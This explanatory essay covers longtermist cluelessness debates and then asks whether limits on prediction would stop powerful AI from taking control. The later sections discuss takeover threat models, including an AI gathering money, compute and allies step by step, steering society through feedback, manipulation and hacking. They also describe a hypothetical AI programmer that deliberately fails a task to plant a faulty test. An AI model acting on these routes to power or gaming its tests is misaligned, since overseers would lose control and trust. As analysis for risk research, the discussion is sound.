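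According to the *conceptual premise*, if your understanding of the consequences of two acts is vague enough, you have no grounds to expect that your idealised self would rate either act higher, or rate them equal. The *empirical premise* is that everyone's understanding is this vague for every pair of acts. Together, the premises imply that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

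The empirical premise rests on two forms of unawareness. There are possibilities we have never thought of, and others we have thought of only in outline. For instance, "AI systems take over the world" covers a vast number of possible futures, some much better than others.

To model this, DiGiovanni lists the hypotheses an agent has thought of and adds a *catch-all* for every possible world they don't cover. The agent divides each hypothesis into more specific versions and gives each version a value and an imprecise probability. An act's expected value is therefore a range, and the agent again uses the maximality rule to determine whether one act is better than another.

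One of DiGiovanni's examples is work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. The model has four possible long-term outcomes. The table shows one set of estimates for how much the work changes the probability of each, and two estimates of how good each outcome would be:

| Long-term outcome | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
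|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −2.0 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The work does good on the first estimate and harm on the second, although only one number has changed. DiGiovanni calls his figures wild guesses. With these probabilities, the work does good if a future run by benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, which is about twice the value of one run by rogue AI. Even someone confident of that has a reason to doubt that the work does good, according to DiGiovanni, because the probabilities are just as uncertain. He allows for the work raising the chance of rogue AI by up to 1 percentage point, since control research might make AI companies complacent or speed up AI development.

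The catch-all widens the range further. The possibilities we have thought of are not a random sample of all possibilities, since people tend to notice the ones that interest them. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then realise that public sympathy for AI could help a rogue system take over. Perhaps you should now expect more such unpleasant surprises, but it is unclear how many more. To update properly, you would need to know how likely you were to think of this danger given each set of possibilities the catch-all might contain. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help, because it doesn't specify how much probability a new possibility should get.

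DiGiovanni also points to past reversals. Altruists in the Middle Ages might have devoted themselves to spreading Christianity by force, without considering the benefits of science. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that now build it.

DiGiovanni doesn't think that unawareness undermines everyday choices. We could be missing some hypothesis on which a sandwich will kill us, but we understand sandwiches well and have eaten many of them safely. We have neither that understanding nor that experience of an act's effects on the whole future. The difference is one of degree, and he thinks unawareness becomes a problem when the comparison between acts depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

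### Best guesses and intuitions

An altruist, like the manager, has to do something and could act on a best guess, but DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for the choice we make. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, his longer case against precise estimates, he argues that rationality doesn't require determinate beliefs. He admits that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range at least avoids adding precision that the evidence doesn't support.

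Critics also argue that people who commit to precise estimates make better decisions in practice. The short-range forecasting record partly supports this. But to say which method leads to better decisions overall, we need to know which decisions to average over and how much weight to give each. DiGiovanni argues that the objection therefore assumes a precise distribution of the kind in dispute. Commenting on Tremlett and Aldred's competition announcement (*Announcing*, 2026), a reader called Arepo answers that precise estimates have worked in short-term decisions and that no principle separates these from long-term ones. That is a fair point against a sharp boundary, but we can check short-term estimates against results, while nobody has ever checked an estimate of an act's total consequences.

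A more modest defence is that our intuitions only have to be slightly better than chance. Suppose one of two acts is better by 1,000 units, and your intuition is right about which one 51% of the time. Following it then gains 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 units on average. Superforecasters do much better than chance on complicated political questions without modelling every cause, so 51% may seem easy to reach.

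DiGiovanni accepts that this is weak evidence in favour of our intuitions, but he says they might systematically track something other than the truth, such as which arguments happen to circulate among our friends. If our accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 53%, following our intuition is worth between −40 and +60 units, and we're clueless again. The 48% figure needs some defence, because it means we do worse than a coin flip. Bias in which possibilities we notice could cause that, though DiGiovanni doesn't show that it does.

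*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the whole argument to radical scepticism, such as doubt that the external world exists. If we kept only the beliefs we could prove to a sceptic, we would have almost none left. On this view, we can reasonably be more confident that some acts are better than others than we are in the premises of an argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni replies that we can't directly perceive which act has better total consequences, so our judgement is only as good as our grounds for weighing those consequences, and he questions those grounds. He asks only for more reason to favour one act than the other, not for proof.

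### Can the unknown be ignored?

Some philosophers think the answer to simple cluelessness also applies to all other unknown effects. William MacAskill, for example, holds that the chance of doing harm through distant butterfly effects cancels out the chance of doing unexpected good, so we can base our choices on the effects we can estimate.

This works for the neighbour crossing the road. DiGiovanni objects that in other cases, not knowing which way the unknown effects point is different from knowing that they balance. Each new consideration we discover is some evidence about those we haven't discovered, and it would be a coincidence if the total stayed at exactly zero. DiGiovanni claims that this evidence points several ways and that we can't tell how the corrections add up. If it pointed one way, the reader who welcomed it as a guide to correcting our biased estimates would be right.

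Another suggestion is to wager that we aren't clueless. If we're right, some act is better than the others, and if we're wrong, we lose nothing, because no choice is better than any other on impartial grounds.

The wager fails because being clueless leaves the relative value of acts undetermined. It would succeed if being clueless meant that all acts were equally good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that your reasoning is sound and act A is better by 10 units, and a 90% chance that you're clueless and the difference could be anything from −100 to +100. A's expected advantage then lies between −89 and +91. The 10% chance shifts the range by only one unit, so it doesn't settle which act is better.

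The wager does show that DiGiovanni's argument gives nobody an impartial reason to change course, so someone who already works on malaria can carry on. But if another moral consideration favours a different job, the argument would leave no impartial reason to weigh against it.

### Learning first

Perhaps an altruist who can't compare malaria nets with AI research should study the question, save money and keep options open. This reply can be strong. For the bass manager, surveying the herring beat both quotas under every probability in the range. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why learning wouldn't also work for an impartial altruist, when it works in so many other areas of life.

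DiGiovanni answers that learning also has consequences. The manager could consider only the survey's price and results, but an impartial altruist also has to consider who else will use the results. Research on pathogens can help people who want to make weapons, and money saved today may go to a worse cause later. These risks may be small, but the benefit of general research to the distant future is also indirect and uncertain. He accepts that altruists should take a cautious step if it could be justified without arbitrary estimates.

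*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulations to defend learning. It was prompted by the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, which invited attacks on DiGiovanni's argument in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

The main simulation has ten possible interventions and a safe option worth exactly zero. Each intervention has a fixed true value per step, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half do harm. An agent that tries one sees a noisy measurement of its value. Each run lasts 500 steps, and the table gives the average total over 300 runs:

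| Policy | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Starts from one prior and acts when an intervention looks better than the safe option | About 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely | Starts from a set of priors and picks at random among options that no other option clearly beats | About 670 |
| Imprecise, keeps to the status quo | Has the same set of priors but acts only if an intervention's worst-case estimate is above zero | 0 |
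| Random | Picks any intervention | Near 0 |

An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770, so both successful learners came fairly close. The cautious agent never acted. Its priors allowed each intervention's average value to be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.5, so every worst case began below zero, and without acting it got no evidence to narrow the range. The free-picking agent started with the same uncertainty but picked an option anyway. By step 100, it had narrowed its options from eleven to fewer than two on average. Making the interventions harmful on average and the measurements noisier didn't change the pattern.

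This is good evidence against treating inaction as the default when results are visible, as they are for a manager considering an experimental cut in the quota. It has little bearing on effects that nobody will ever observe. In the simulation, the agent measures the quantity that determines its score, whereas a charity can measure malaria cases but not the total welfare of the future. The simulation also includes an option known to be worth zero, which an impartial altruist doesn't have, because doing nothing also changes who is born.

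A second simulation removes the feedback, and the agent chooses only once, between two acts whose values are equal and opposite. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess gained 0.001 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero and the same as tossing a coin. On this basis, dan.pandori concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. But the program generated each guess independently of the truth, so the guesses couldn't have done better than a coin, and the result doesn't show whether real people's guesses contain any information.

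The third model is a calculation about exploring. A familiar activity yields 1 unit per step. An unfamiliar one yields 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise does 50 units of harm on first contact, after which the agent goes back to the familiar one. Over T steps, exploring gains T units if things go well and loses 51 if they don't, counting the step it missed. It is worthwhile on average if

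pT > 51(1 − p), or p > 51/(T + 51).

Exploring is the better choice when p is above 0.34 for 100 steps, or above 0.09 for 500. An agent that can only place p between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, because its whole range is above 0.09. The essay concludes that an agent that can't rank single acts can still have good reason to prefer a policy of exploring and adapting.

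In a reply to the essay, DiGiovanni says that he never recommended inaction, only denied that there are impartial reasons for or against it. He grants that exploring does better if T is long enough, but says we don't know T. With p as low as 0.15, exploring does better only if there are at least 290 steps, so an agent that thinks it may have only 100 can't rank the two policies. He also notes that one visit in the model reveals everything that matters about the unfamiliar activity, whereas in reality people keep discovering new considerations without knowing whether they have found the ones that determine if an act does more good than harm. dan.pandori accepts the first point and regards the rest as a disagreement about how much we can learn. That seems right, and the models can't settle this disagreement because how much an agent can learn is one of their assumptions.

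### Counting only the consequences we have a clue about

The most developed reply keeps the impartial aim but restricts which consequences guide the choice. A donor might reason that bed nets save lives soon, which is a reason to buy them, and that their other effects give her no reason against buying them because she is clueless about those effects.

*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (2026), another competition essay, defends a version of this. Its steps are roughly as follows:

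1. We can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing also has consequences.
2. A choice is meaningful only if we make it for reasons we can know.
3. Consequences we are clueless about can't supply such reasons, so for the purpose of choosing they are like events we can't affect.
4. Other consequences can still supply reasons.
5. We should therefore choose on the basis of all the consequences we aren't clueless about, and only those.

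The essay compares this to the philosopher Nicholas Maxwell's reply to scepticism about science. Maxwell argues that we can't prove the world is orderly enough to understand, but enquiry is hopeless if it isn't, so it is rational to proceed as if it is. On the essay's account, distant people still matter as much as anyone. We leave out some effects on them only because we can't tell what those effects are, and we should try to find out more.

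Beyond the cluelessness horizon, an agent has no basis for judging which act does better, whereas a forecaster looking past a predictable horizon can still fall back on a baseline. The effects of a superintelligent AI could lie beyond the cluelessness horizon even if they arrive within a few years, because the horizon isn't a date.

DiGiovanni had already objected to this kind of reasoning, because we can divide up consequences in different ways. A donor could just as well start with a possible future containing an astronomical number of happy lives, note that bed nets might make it less likely, and declare everything else too uncertain to count. The essay answers that we can't attach a meaningful probability to that future, so it lies beyond the horizon.

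That deals with the far-fetched example but not with a more ordinary one from a reader's comment. Suppose a campaign to reduce meat-eating is good for farmed animals and bad for wild ones, and we can't tell which effect is larger. We are then clueless about the combined effect, though not about the effect on either group alone. We can't use the test to decide whether to count one group, the other or neither.

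DiGiovanni later added that step 3 misdescribes the problem. We have information about many of the consequences, but it is ambiguous. An ambiguous reason can still count against an act, so we can't treat it like an event we can't influence. The essay gives a sensible procedure for someone who wants to do good within a knowable range, but it doesn't show that this person expects to do good overall, which was the impartial altruist's original aim.

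Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé (2025) make the idea more exact with a theory called *bracketing*. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains its two main forms. In the *bottom-up* form, we set aside each person for whom we can't tell which act is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. In the *top-down* form, we look for the largest groups for which we can tell which act is better overall. The two forms can lead to different choices. Suppose act A is clearly worse for one person, and we can't tell how it affects any other individual, but we can tell that it benefits everyone taken together. Top-down bracketing favours A, but bottom-up bracketing rejects it because only the effect on that one person counts. Impartial Partially defends the bottom-up form by arguing that reasons to help come from particular people. That form may still give little guidance about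 bed nets, which seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

### What the judges decided

Aldred and Tremlett reported in *Results* (29 August 2026) that the competition had drawn 76 entries. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who helped develop bracketing. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* shared second prize, while neither *The Learning Trap* nor the horizon argument won a prize or reached the published shortlist. The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, and said that the entries hadn't significantly changed their minds. All three had published work on one side of the debate, so their response is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

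In his winning entry, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities and shows that DiGiovanni's conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so your probabilities for it run from below 1% to above 99%. You can take a gamble that saves 100 people if the claim is true, take one that saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain option at every probability. But if you toss a coin to decide which gamble to take, you save 50 people on average whatever the probability is. You are therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to saving one person, so some acts can be ranked even with imprecise probabilities.

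The same reasoning covers any act that isn't the best available under any of your distributions, because some random mixture of other acts always beats it. Thornley suggests avoiding such acts and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. Clifton found the argument interesting but objected that an act can be best under one distribution and terrible under another, so being best under one is a very weak reason to choose it. The argument does refute the claim that no act is ever preferable to any other. But a clueless altruist still has many permissible options, and may be unable to identify the mixture that beats a bad act.

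*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026), which shared second prize, proposes that preferences come in degrees. One of its formulas takes the range of values each act might have and divides the difference between the two midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If act A is worth between −8 and 12 and act B between −10 and 10, the midpoints are 2 and 0, and A is preferable to degree 2/20 = 0.1. A score above 1 means that the ranges don't overlap. Using degrees avoids an awkward result of the maximality rule, under which a preference for A can disappear if even one distribution doesn't favor A. But the score depends on where the ranges end, and Clifton thinks those ends are too vague in practice to say even that one act is slightly preferable.

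### Agents with narrower goals

If DiGiovanni is right, his conclusion applies to impartial altruism and to other values with a similarly broad scope. An agent that cares only about a fishery, a patient or the next ten years can ignore most of the consequences that cause the problem. It is unaware of fewer consequences that matter to it, and it can often check its estimates against results.

A bounded goal also limits how much the catch-all can matter. Suppose the manager gives at least 95% probability to the models on the list, and a small quota is better by £1 million under every one of them. If profits can never differ by more than £10 million, the unknown possibilities can count against the small quota by at most 0.05 × 10 = £0.5 million. Its overall advantage is therefore at least 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 = £0.45 million. If the unknown possibilities could involve a difference of £1 billion, the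 same 5% could outweigh the small quota's advantage under the listed models.

A discount factor sets a similar limit. If an agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it uses γ = 0.99, everything after the first thousand steps adds up to at most about 0.004, out of a possible 100. Being clueless about the distant future has almost no effect on this agent's choices, because it barely values that future. Most impartial altruists can't easily adopt this solution, because they think it's arbitrary to care less about people merely because they live later.

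A narrow goal doesn't guarantee a clear choice. A manager judged on the stock in thirty years, with no idea that herring matter, may be in nearly as bad a position as the altruist. The 95% in the example could be badly wrong.

DiGiovanni points out that people still have other values, such as honesty and compassion, which can guide action without a forecast of total consequences. This may not remove the difficulty entirely. One of the judges, quoted by Tremlett and Aldred, observes that any plausible moral view has to count consequences to some extent. Its defenders should hold, for example, that saving two drowning children is better than saving one. They then have to explain why those consequences count when the unforeseeable effects of saving the second child don't.

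## Do limits on prediction limit powerful long-term agents?

An AI system that runs a company for profit has a much narrower goal than an impartial altruist, so it may have good reason to prefer some acts to others. But it still acts in a world that nobody can forecast far ahead. Does that stop a very intelligent system from gaining much by planning over years? The answer matters for the debate about *loss of control*, the scenario in which AI systems pursue long-term goals that conflict with people's interests and become too powerful to stop.

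### The case for a limit

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that some systems will have long-term goals. They doubt that those systems would dominate everyone else, because they argue that this would require AI with long-term goals to be much more useful in several key fields than AI without them.

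In their terms, a goal is short-term if people can judge the finished product on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a chess game. Raising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that a strategy works until the company has followed it.

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that greater intelligence can reduce forecast errors before the predictable horizon but not after it. Suppose the bass manager's forecasts have skill for three years, and a far more intelligent manager's for seven. The second manager has an advantage for seven years, but from year eight on both do best by using the long-run average. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human engineer, and an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

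Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An adviser can recommend a decision and explain it by its effect on something measurable, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive would be better than a human with such advisers only if it found strategies that nobody could explain so simply. In chess, for example, the only justification for sacrificing a queen may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman think the world is too unpredictable for such strategies to work in business or politics, and they doubt that a board would follow one blindly for years.

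They also think long-term AI is harder to train. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward in 37% of attempts at a 100-step task but in only 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step one. Developers have used reinforcement learning well beyond games since 2022, but mostly on tasks whose results they can check fairly soon.

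Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short tasks would have little reason to develop long-term goals. Their example is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Once deployed, it also writes the tests for its own later code. It could fail one task on purpose to plant a faulty test that makes later tasks easy, but its training never rewarded it for giving up one reward to gain others.

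Critics see two ways long-term goals could develop anyway. If short-term rewards led systems to cheat, companies might respond by rewarding results over longer periods. A system might also acquire a long-term goal by accident, then do well in training because doing so helps it keep that goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people want many other things. How often training would produce long-term goals in either way is an empirical question that arguments about forecasting can't settle.

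### Test scores from the Swedish army

As evidence that long-term decisions depend less on information processing, Barak and Edelman use test scores that Dal Bó and colleagues took from Swedish army entrance examinations. The scores are for men, and the table shows how far each group's average was above the general average:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (Swedish kronor) |
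|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The leaders earn more than the professionals but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

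Other explanations fit the table at least as well. People must pass examinations to enter medicine and law, while voters and boards also look for other qualities. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful trait, such as charisma, would produce the same pattern.

A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If success as a leader depended equally on sixteen unrelated traits, including intelligence, and leaders were the top 0.1% on the total, their average intelligence would be only 0.84 standard deviations above the general average. That is almost exactly the figure for heads of large companies, even though intelligence matters as much as any other trait in this calculation. But the calculation also gives Barak and Edelman some support. An agent that was average in the other fifteen traits would need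 intelligence more than 13 standard deviations above average to match those leaders' average total.

The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85. If running a larger company takes longer-range decisions, the argument implies that the scores should fall instead. And we can't infer from human scores what happens far above the human range.

### Room above human skill

AI Impacts calls the gap between human performance and the best possible performance *headroom*. Noughts and crosses has almost none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. Pinball also has little, because the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable. A machine would have to win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board.

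This supports part of Barak and Edelman's case, but AI Impacts corrects one step. Beyond the predictable horizon, the best available method may be a rule of thumb, and finding good rules of thumb can take a lot of skill. The gain from each additional bit of intelligence falls in a chaotic system. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between a superintelligent AI and people with narrower AI may be smaller than one might expect, but thinks it unlikely that such people could compete effectively. Many things people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable.

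It is disputed whether the difficulty of predicting human behaviour would stop an AI from manipulating people. Activity in some networks of neurons is chaotic, and errors in predicting it can grow severalfold within a second. AI Impacts infers that an AI couldn't manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of that person's brain and choosing the one that worked. But advertisers and confidence tricksters don't need such a simulation, because they rely on what usually works. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical of superhuman persuasion, and say that an adult's greater intelligence helps little in getting a bone from a dog. Critics reply that an adult can offer the dog something it wants more, which another dog wouldn't think of doing.

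A broader objection is that arguments from chaos apply to people as well as AI. If planning needs prediction and much of the world is chaotic, it would seem that people can't achieve much by planning either, yet they have travelled to the moon and lived through Antarctic winters. A conclusion about AI alone would require that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding, which is hard to defend while scientists keep finding more.

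### Growth that doesn't settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, argued in reply to Barak and Edelman that they had misapplied chaos theory. In the chaotic systems they have in mind, the possible states lie within fixed limits, and the system eventually settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it started. The fish pond is an example because its stock always lies between empty and full. Wealth and technology also have physical limits, but these are so distant that growth could continue for a long time. An early advantage may therefore last or even grow.

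Suppose two firms start with equal wealth. One firm's wealth typically grows by 5% a year and the other's by 3%. Luck moves each firm's yearly growth up or down by about 15 percentage points, independently of the other's. Forecasts of either firm's wealth become less accurate further into the future, but the forecast that the faster-growing firm will be ahead becomes more accurate, with a 54% chance of being right after one year, 74% after 50 years and 90% after 200.

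Barak answered that the future has a predictable trend and a chaotic part. In his view, the chaotic part is noise in the long run, and a simple baseline is the best forecast of the trend. He expected simple rules to do best over long periods because complicated ones tend to be more sensitive to noise. Kosoy wasn't persuaded, arguing that the world has slow processes as well as fast ones, and that a planner can choose a goal for the slow ones and then work out what the fast ones have to do to reach it.

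Barak's answer describes forecasting reasonably well, but the faster firm still has an advantage. It can forecast the economy with the same simple baseline as everyone else and still pull ahead by making better products each month. Barak and Edelman could reply that its rival can buy the same short-term AI to make its own products. The disagreement is then about how much of AI's ability people can use for goals they choose.

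Kosoy doubts that they can use all of it, because even short-term goals can be hard to specify. Her first example was defending computers against a hostile AI. Barak replied that hacking is a fairly well-specified task, since experts catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and anyone can check whether an attack works. Kosoy conceded that it was an especially bad example for her case. But she added that a proof of software security holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are true, and asked how anyone would verify that defences against a biological attack were foolproof. This is structural uncertainty again, because a check can cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

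A hostile AI might also avoid plans that take years. If its greatest advantage is in short tasks such as hacking, it could choose a plan made up of them. Barak expected attackers and defenders, both using AI, to keep competing, and saw no reason to assume that the attackers would win. That may be right, but it is a claim about the balance of attack and defence rather than about limits on prediction.

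### Predicting a system and steering it

Prediction and control are different abilities, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same. An agent can often keep a system in the state it wants without being able to predict what the system would do if left alone.

Suppose a ball sits on top of a ridge, and its distance from the top doubles every second. Someone who places it within 1 mm of the top can't tell which side it will be on ten seconds later, because an error of 1 mm grows to 1,024 mm. But a controller that measures the ball's position every second to within 1 mm, and pushes it back by twice the measured distance, keeps it within 2 mm of the top, because the push cancels everything except twice the measurement error.

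The controller never predicts more than one second ahead, but its control makes the ball's position predictable for much longer. Anyone who knows that the controller is working can forecast the ball's position an hour from now to within 2 mm.

Control of this kind has its own limits:

- **Frequency.** If the controller measures the ball only every five seconds, the ball can drift 32 mm. At every ten seconds it can drift a metre.
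- **Strength.** If the controller can push the ball by at most 10 cm each second, it can't recover a ball that is more than 10 cm from the top.
- **Opposition.** If a rival always pushes the other way by 4 cm, the controller can't recover the ball beyond 6 cm.

AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainty builds up. A single intervention today, however well chosen, wouldn't produce a particular storm next month.

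The distinction rules out one kind of story about superintelligence, in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. The AI would have to predict every event in the chain from the start, and chaos would make at least one of them unpredictable. An AI that can keep watching and intervening doesn't need such a plan. For example, it can set up a company, see how it does, and change course.

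But people, unlike the ball, can notice what an AI is doing, oppose it, and make their own choices hard to predict. An AI trying to steer a society would also need to observe the variables that matter, just as the bass manager needed to know about herring. And feedback can't undo a permanent loss, such as the extinction of the bass or the AI's own shutdown.

Barak later suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if nobody can explain it as progress on any combination of short-term measures. His and Edelman's argument is strongest against such strategies. It is much weaker against an AI that gains money, computing power and political support step by step, because people could measure each gain. Such an AI would still have a long-term goal, which would determine how it used them.

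### Resources and open options

An agent that can't forecast which opportunities will arise can prepare for many of them at once. Suppose a fishing company is choosing a boat to use in ten years and doesn't know which species will be plentiful then. A specialised bass boat will earn 10 if bass are plentiful and nothing otherwise. A boat that can switch between species will earn 8 whichever one is plentiful. The bass boat is better only if the probability of plentiful bass is above 80%. If the company knows only that this probability is between 20% and 70%, the adaptable boat is still the better choice.

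Money, computing power and allies are useful in many situations and for very different goals. Agents with different final goals would therefore have reason to seek many of the same resources, a tendency that researchers who worry about loss of control call *instrumental convergence*. Structural uncertainty can strengthen this tendency, because an agent that expects surprises has more use for reserves, and it can recognize this without a detailed forecast.

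But reserves have drawbacks. In the example, the company gives up 2 if bass turn out to be plentiful. Rivals can also build up reserves, and people have a reason to stop an AI that gathers far more resources than its task requires. So uncertainty gives a long-term agent a motive to acquire power, but that does not mean it would succeed.

### When a long forecast is worth having

In *Prediction* (2018, final version 2021), the economists Millner and Heyen ask how much an agent gains from accurate forecasts at different distances into the future. In their model, the best choice changes from one period to the next, and the agent loses more the further its own choice is from the best one. It can adjust in every period, but it loses more by making a large change at once than by making the same change in several small steps. Each period, it also receives new forecasts of all future periods, so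 a forecast made ten periods ahead is later replaced by one made nine periods ahead, then eight.

The agent's best policy is a weighted average of its previous choice and the choices it expects to be best now and later:

new choice = a × previous choice + b₀ × best choice now + b₁ × best choice next period + …

The weights depend on the discount factor and on α, which measures the penalty for changing the previous choice. With a discount factor of 0.95 and α = 3, the agent follows less than a tenth of the variation in what would be best. The previous choice gets 58% of the weight, the present period 19%, the next period 11% and the one after that 6%. Periods ten or more steps ahead together get about 0.1%.

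To compare the value of forecasts at different ranges, Millner and Heyen gave the agent a hypothetical fixed amount of accuracy to divide among them. The agent put most of it into forecasts one to four steps ahead and very little into anything beyond ten, even when adjustment costs were very high and the distant future was far more uncertain than the near future. A calculation that ignored later updates often gave the opposite answer. Updating matters because the distant future eventually becomes the near future, when an agent with good short-range forecasts can correct its earlier mistakes.

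A long forecast is worth more when the agent can't correct itself later. The American Economic Association's summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather turns bad two months later. A manager deciding whether to risk the permanent collapse of a fishery is in a similar position. The model leaves out such cases, because every adjustment in it has a finite cost and a mistake does the same harm whatever the state of the world.

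Millner and Heyen's result also assumes that the agent can't affect its environment. They say that their conclusions therefore suit individuals and firms better than large entities whose actions change the uncertainties they face. A very powerful AI would be such an entity. For less powerful agents, the result supports both sides of the dispute. People would lose little by being unable to match any ten-year forecasts an AI made. But an AI could do well over ten years without such forecasts if it responded better than people did each month.

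### Measuring long tasks

The most widely cited measurements of AI on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task at which the model is likely to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AI usually finishes several times faster. The time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how far ahead the model plans.

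Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

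METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, task length would reach a working year in mid-2028.

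These are mostly software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Results on other kinds of work can be very different. A note from METR (2026) reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. This is partly because a company's own experts work much faster than the outsiders whose completion times set METR's task lengths.

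Other tests use paid or professional work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

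Hardly any of this tests strategy over years. A week of programming that ends in a working program is a short-term task in Barak and Edelman's sense, and so is a freelance project that a client can accept or reject. Marcus makes a related point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects that last months or years. Combining short tasks doesn't make a long one, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

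Simulated businesses come closer. An agent may run a shop or a vending machine for months of simulated time, tracking its stock, prices and suppliers. This tests whether it can pursue one goal consistently through thousands of decisions. But the designers wrote the rules that the customers and suppliers follow, so the simulation is unlikely to contain an influence that nobody suspected. Developers can also restart the simulation as often as they like, while a company can't restart a real market.

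Measured progress on checkable work has been rapid, as Barak and Edelman predicted. This progress strengthens both the people in their thought experiment and any AI rival. It also means that AI now makes more of the intermediate decisions in a project, so the human part of the partnership is shrinking.

### What each side should expect to see

If Barak and Edelman are right, AI's lead over people who use AI should shrink as goals become longer-term and harder to check. Companies with human leaders and AI staff should keep pace with companies that AI runs alone. When an AI's strategy succeeds, people should usually be able to explain its success by its effect on sales, costs or some other measure.

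Critics of Barak and Edelman should expect companies run by AI to pull ahead, and the gap to widen with time. They should also expect human leaders to slow their companies down, so that eventually the most successful companies are those whose leaders approve whatever the AI proposes. Something similar has happened in chess. Barak and Edelman mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program consistently beat programs alone, but that programs are now so strong that the person would presumably add nothing. Chess has fixed rules and a quick result, so the same needn't happen in business.

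Real companies will provide this evidence slowly. If 60% of AI-run companies and 50% of human-led ones succeeded over ten years, researchers would need about 200 companies of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. They would also have to make sure that the human leaders were making the decisions themselves.

Experiments could give a partial answer sooner. Barak and Edelman suggest testing how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning in models of different complexity. On their view, the more complex models' advantage should shrink towards zero as the environment becomes less predictable. The critics would also expect it to shrink, but to stay above zero wherever an agent can observe the results, act again and keep its gains. If they are right, a small advantage at each step should add up to a large one over a long run, as it does for the faster-growing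 firm.
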